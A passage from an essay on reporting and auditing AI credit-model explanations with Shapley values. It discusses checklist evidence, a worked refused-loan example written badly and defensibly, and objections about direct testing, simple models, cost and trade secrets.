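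Some medical guidance is more specific about explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends reporting the reference data and sampling strategy used for SHAP, and comparing SHAP's rankings with known disease markers and with the results of tests that remove or cover parts of the input. *Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification*, a review of colorectal cancer models, recommends that researchers specify the intended user and decision in advance and report whether explanations are consistent across patient subgroups. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides broader reporting guidance for clinical prediction models.

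*From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review, found that only 16 of 169 studies reported any explanation method. It also noted that using one did not in itself show that the explanations were stable or useful to doctors.

### Do checklists work?

The best evidence comes from other fields, and it suggests that checklists nobody enforces do little to improve reporting. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts on animal research submitted to PLOS ONE into two groups. For one group, the journal asked the researchers to complete a checklist showing where the manuscript covered each item of a reporting guideline. No accepted paper in either group met the whole guideline. Compliance improved on only one of its 38 parts, the description of how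 the animals were kept, where it rose from 52% to 74%.

The journal never checked the completed checklists against the manuscripts, and it let papers proceed even if the researchers ignored the request. Hair and colleagues mention that reporting did improve at ten Nature journals, relative to comparable journals, when they made a checklist mandatory. A regulator who adopts a checklist for explanations should therefore have someone check the entries and return incomplete reports.

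Better reporting also does not guarantee better auditing. *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools* (Asare and Wright, 2004) gave 69 financial auditors the facts of a real fraud case. Those with a standard risk checklist rated the risk lower than those without one, and those with a standard audit programme designed less effective procedures. The standard tools may have drawn attention away from what was unusual about the case. This is a single experiment on a different kind of audit, but it is a good reason to use the ten practices for writing up evidence rather than as a checklist for finding faults.

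### One finding, written twice

An auditor could report the refused loan like this:

> A SHAP analysis of the bank's credit model proves that low wages caused the refusal. They account for 78% of the decision. Because better-paid customers are safer borrowers, the model works as intended. The analysis found no evidence of discrimination.

She could defend the following version, in which the dates and version numbers are invented:

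> On 2 November 2026, the auditor examined version 4.1 of the credit model through the bank's query service. She followed a plan filed on 20 October and compared the applicant with customers who had repaid, because the applicant wanted to know how she differed from them. The applicant scored 90 points, the cut-off was 120, and the 1,000 repaying customers in the training data averaged 165. Marginal Shapley values attribute 58 points of the 75-point gap from that average to wages and 17 to savings. The auditor's script (release 1.3) used all 1,000 customers and no random sampling. In control tests, it correctly measured a planted penalty and gave zero to an input the model could not use. Compared with all customers in the training data, the applicant's wages raised her score by 17 points. With her savings unchanged, the model refused her at wages of 57 and approved her at 58. With her wages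 unchanged, it refused her at savings of 79 and approved her at 80. The audit did not examine whether wages predict repayment, whether the bank recorded the applicant's details correctly, or how the model treats any group of applicants.

The word "caused" is too strong because the applicant would also have got the loan with the same wages and more savings. Sarpong and Commey list this among the common misreadings of attributions. Another misreading is that raising a feature by one unit changes the prediction by its attribution. In this model, one more unit of wages adds 1.7 points, not 58. The longer version prevents both errors by giving the wages and savings at which the decision changes.

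The short version gives the 78% figure without naming the reference group and leaves out the comparison in which her wages count in her favour.

The sentence about safer borrowers is a claim about the world, but the auditor did not look at repayment outcomes for people with different wages. The last sentence is true only because she did not look for discrimination. She examined one applicant and two inputs, which could not show how the model treats women or an ethnic minority.

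### Why not just test the model?

The most convincing evidence in the longer version is the change from refusal to approval between wages of 57 and 58. The auditor could have found it without Shapley values, and then she would not have had to justify reference data or name a variant. Direct evidence also accounted for most of the reports' usefulness in Yoo's experiment with policy audits. When the report writer received internal evidence as well as notes on the policy passage, the reports became more useful in 17 of 60 cases, less useful in three and no different in 40, while misuse of evidence increased in all 60.

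This is a strong objection to explanations that stand alone, but a direct test requires the auditor to know what to change. She can change features one at a time, but testing every pair in a model with 652 features on 100 applicants would take more than 21 million altered applications. If attributions narrow the search to 20 features, she needs to test only 190 pairs, or 19,000 altered applications. She might miss a feature that matters only in combination with others, so she should add some pairs chosen at random. Once she finds an effect, the report can present the changed decisions as the evidence and the attributions as her reason for testing those features.

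### Why not require simple models?

Woźnica and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box models. With a model as simple as the credit model, nobody has to wonder whether an explanation is faithful. An explanation of a complex model that is sometimes wrong may be wrong about the applicant. If the explanation is never wrong, the bank could use it in place of the model.

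If a readable model predicts about as well as a complex one, the bank should have to justify choosing the complex one. But simplicity solves fewer problems than it seems to. Woźnica and colleagues included their two-feature model to show that explanations depend on the reference data even when the model is simple, and readable weights don't reveal proxies. A linear model with hundreds of correlated features is only technically readable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate a model only if it has no more than a handful of interacting parts. An audit report on a simple model could leave out the randomisation checks, but it would still have to name the comparison and the people examined.

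### Cost and trade secrets

Complete reporting takes up auditors' and providers' time. According to Verma and colleagues, many developers already regard documentation as time-consuming and unnecessary because they work on several fast-moving projects at once. Repeated runs also take computing time. A full report could reveal a valuable model to competitors or expose the customers in the reference data.

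Much of the required information, such as versions, seeds and settings, is easy to report because the software already stores it. Computing the Shapley values for the refused applicant takes about 3,000 queries. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that many randomised controls require no retraining and that some take no more computation than a single run of the model. Repeatedly explaining large samples and running alternative analyses take more work, but an auditor can limit these to the findings on which her verdict depends.

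Secrecy is harder to deal with. Staufer and colleagues suggest redaction, which works if the public version shows where material was removed, so that readers can tell confidential test results from a test that nobody ran. The regulator can receive the full version, and the bank can publish summary statistics and a hash of the reference data instead of customers' records.

For a simple model, however, even a short finding can reveal the formula. A competitor can take the 30 missing points in the defensible version and divide them by 18 extra units of wages and by 45 extra units of savings to recover both weights. If the public version omits the scores and attributions but keeps the levels at which the decision changes, the competitor learns only that one unit of wages is worth about two and a half units of savings.
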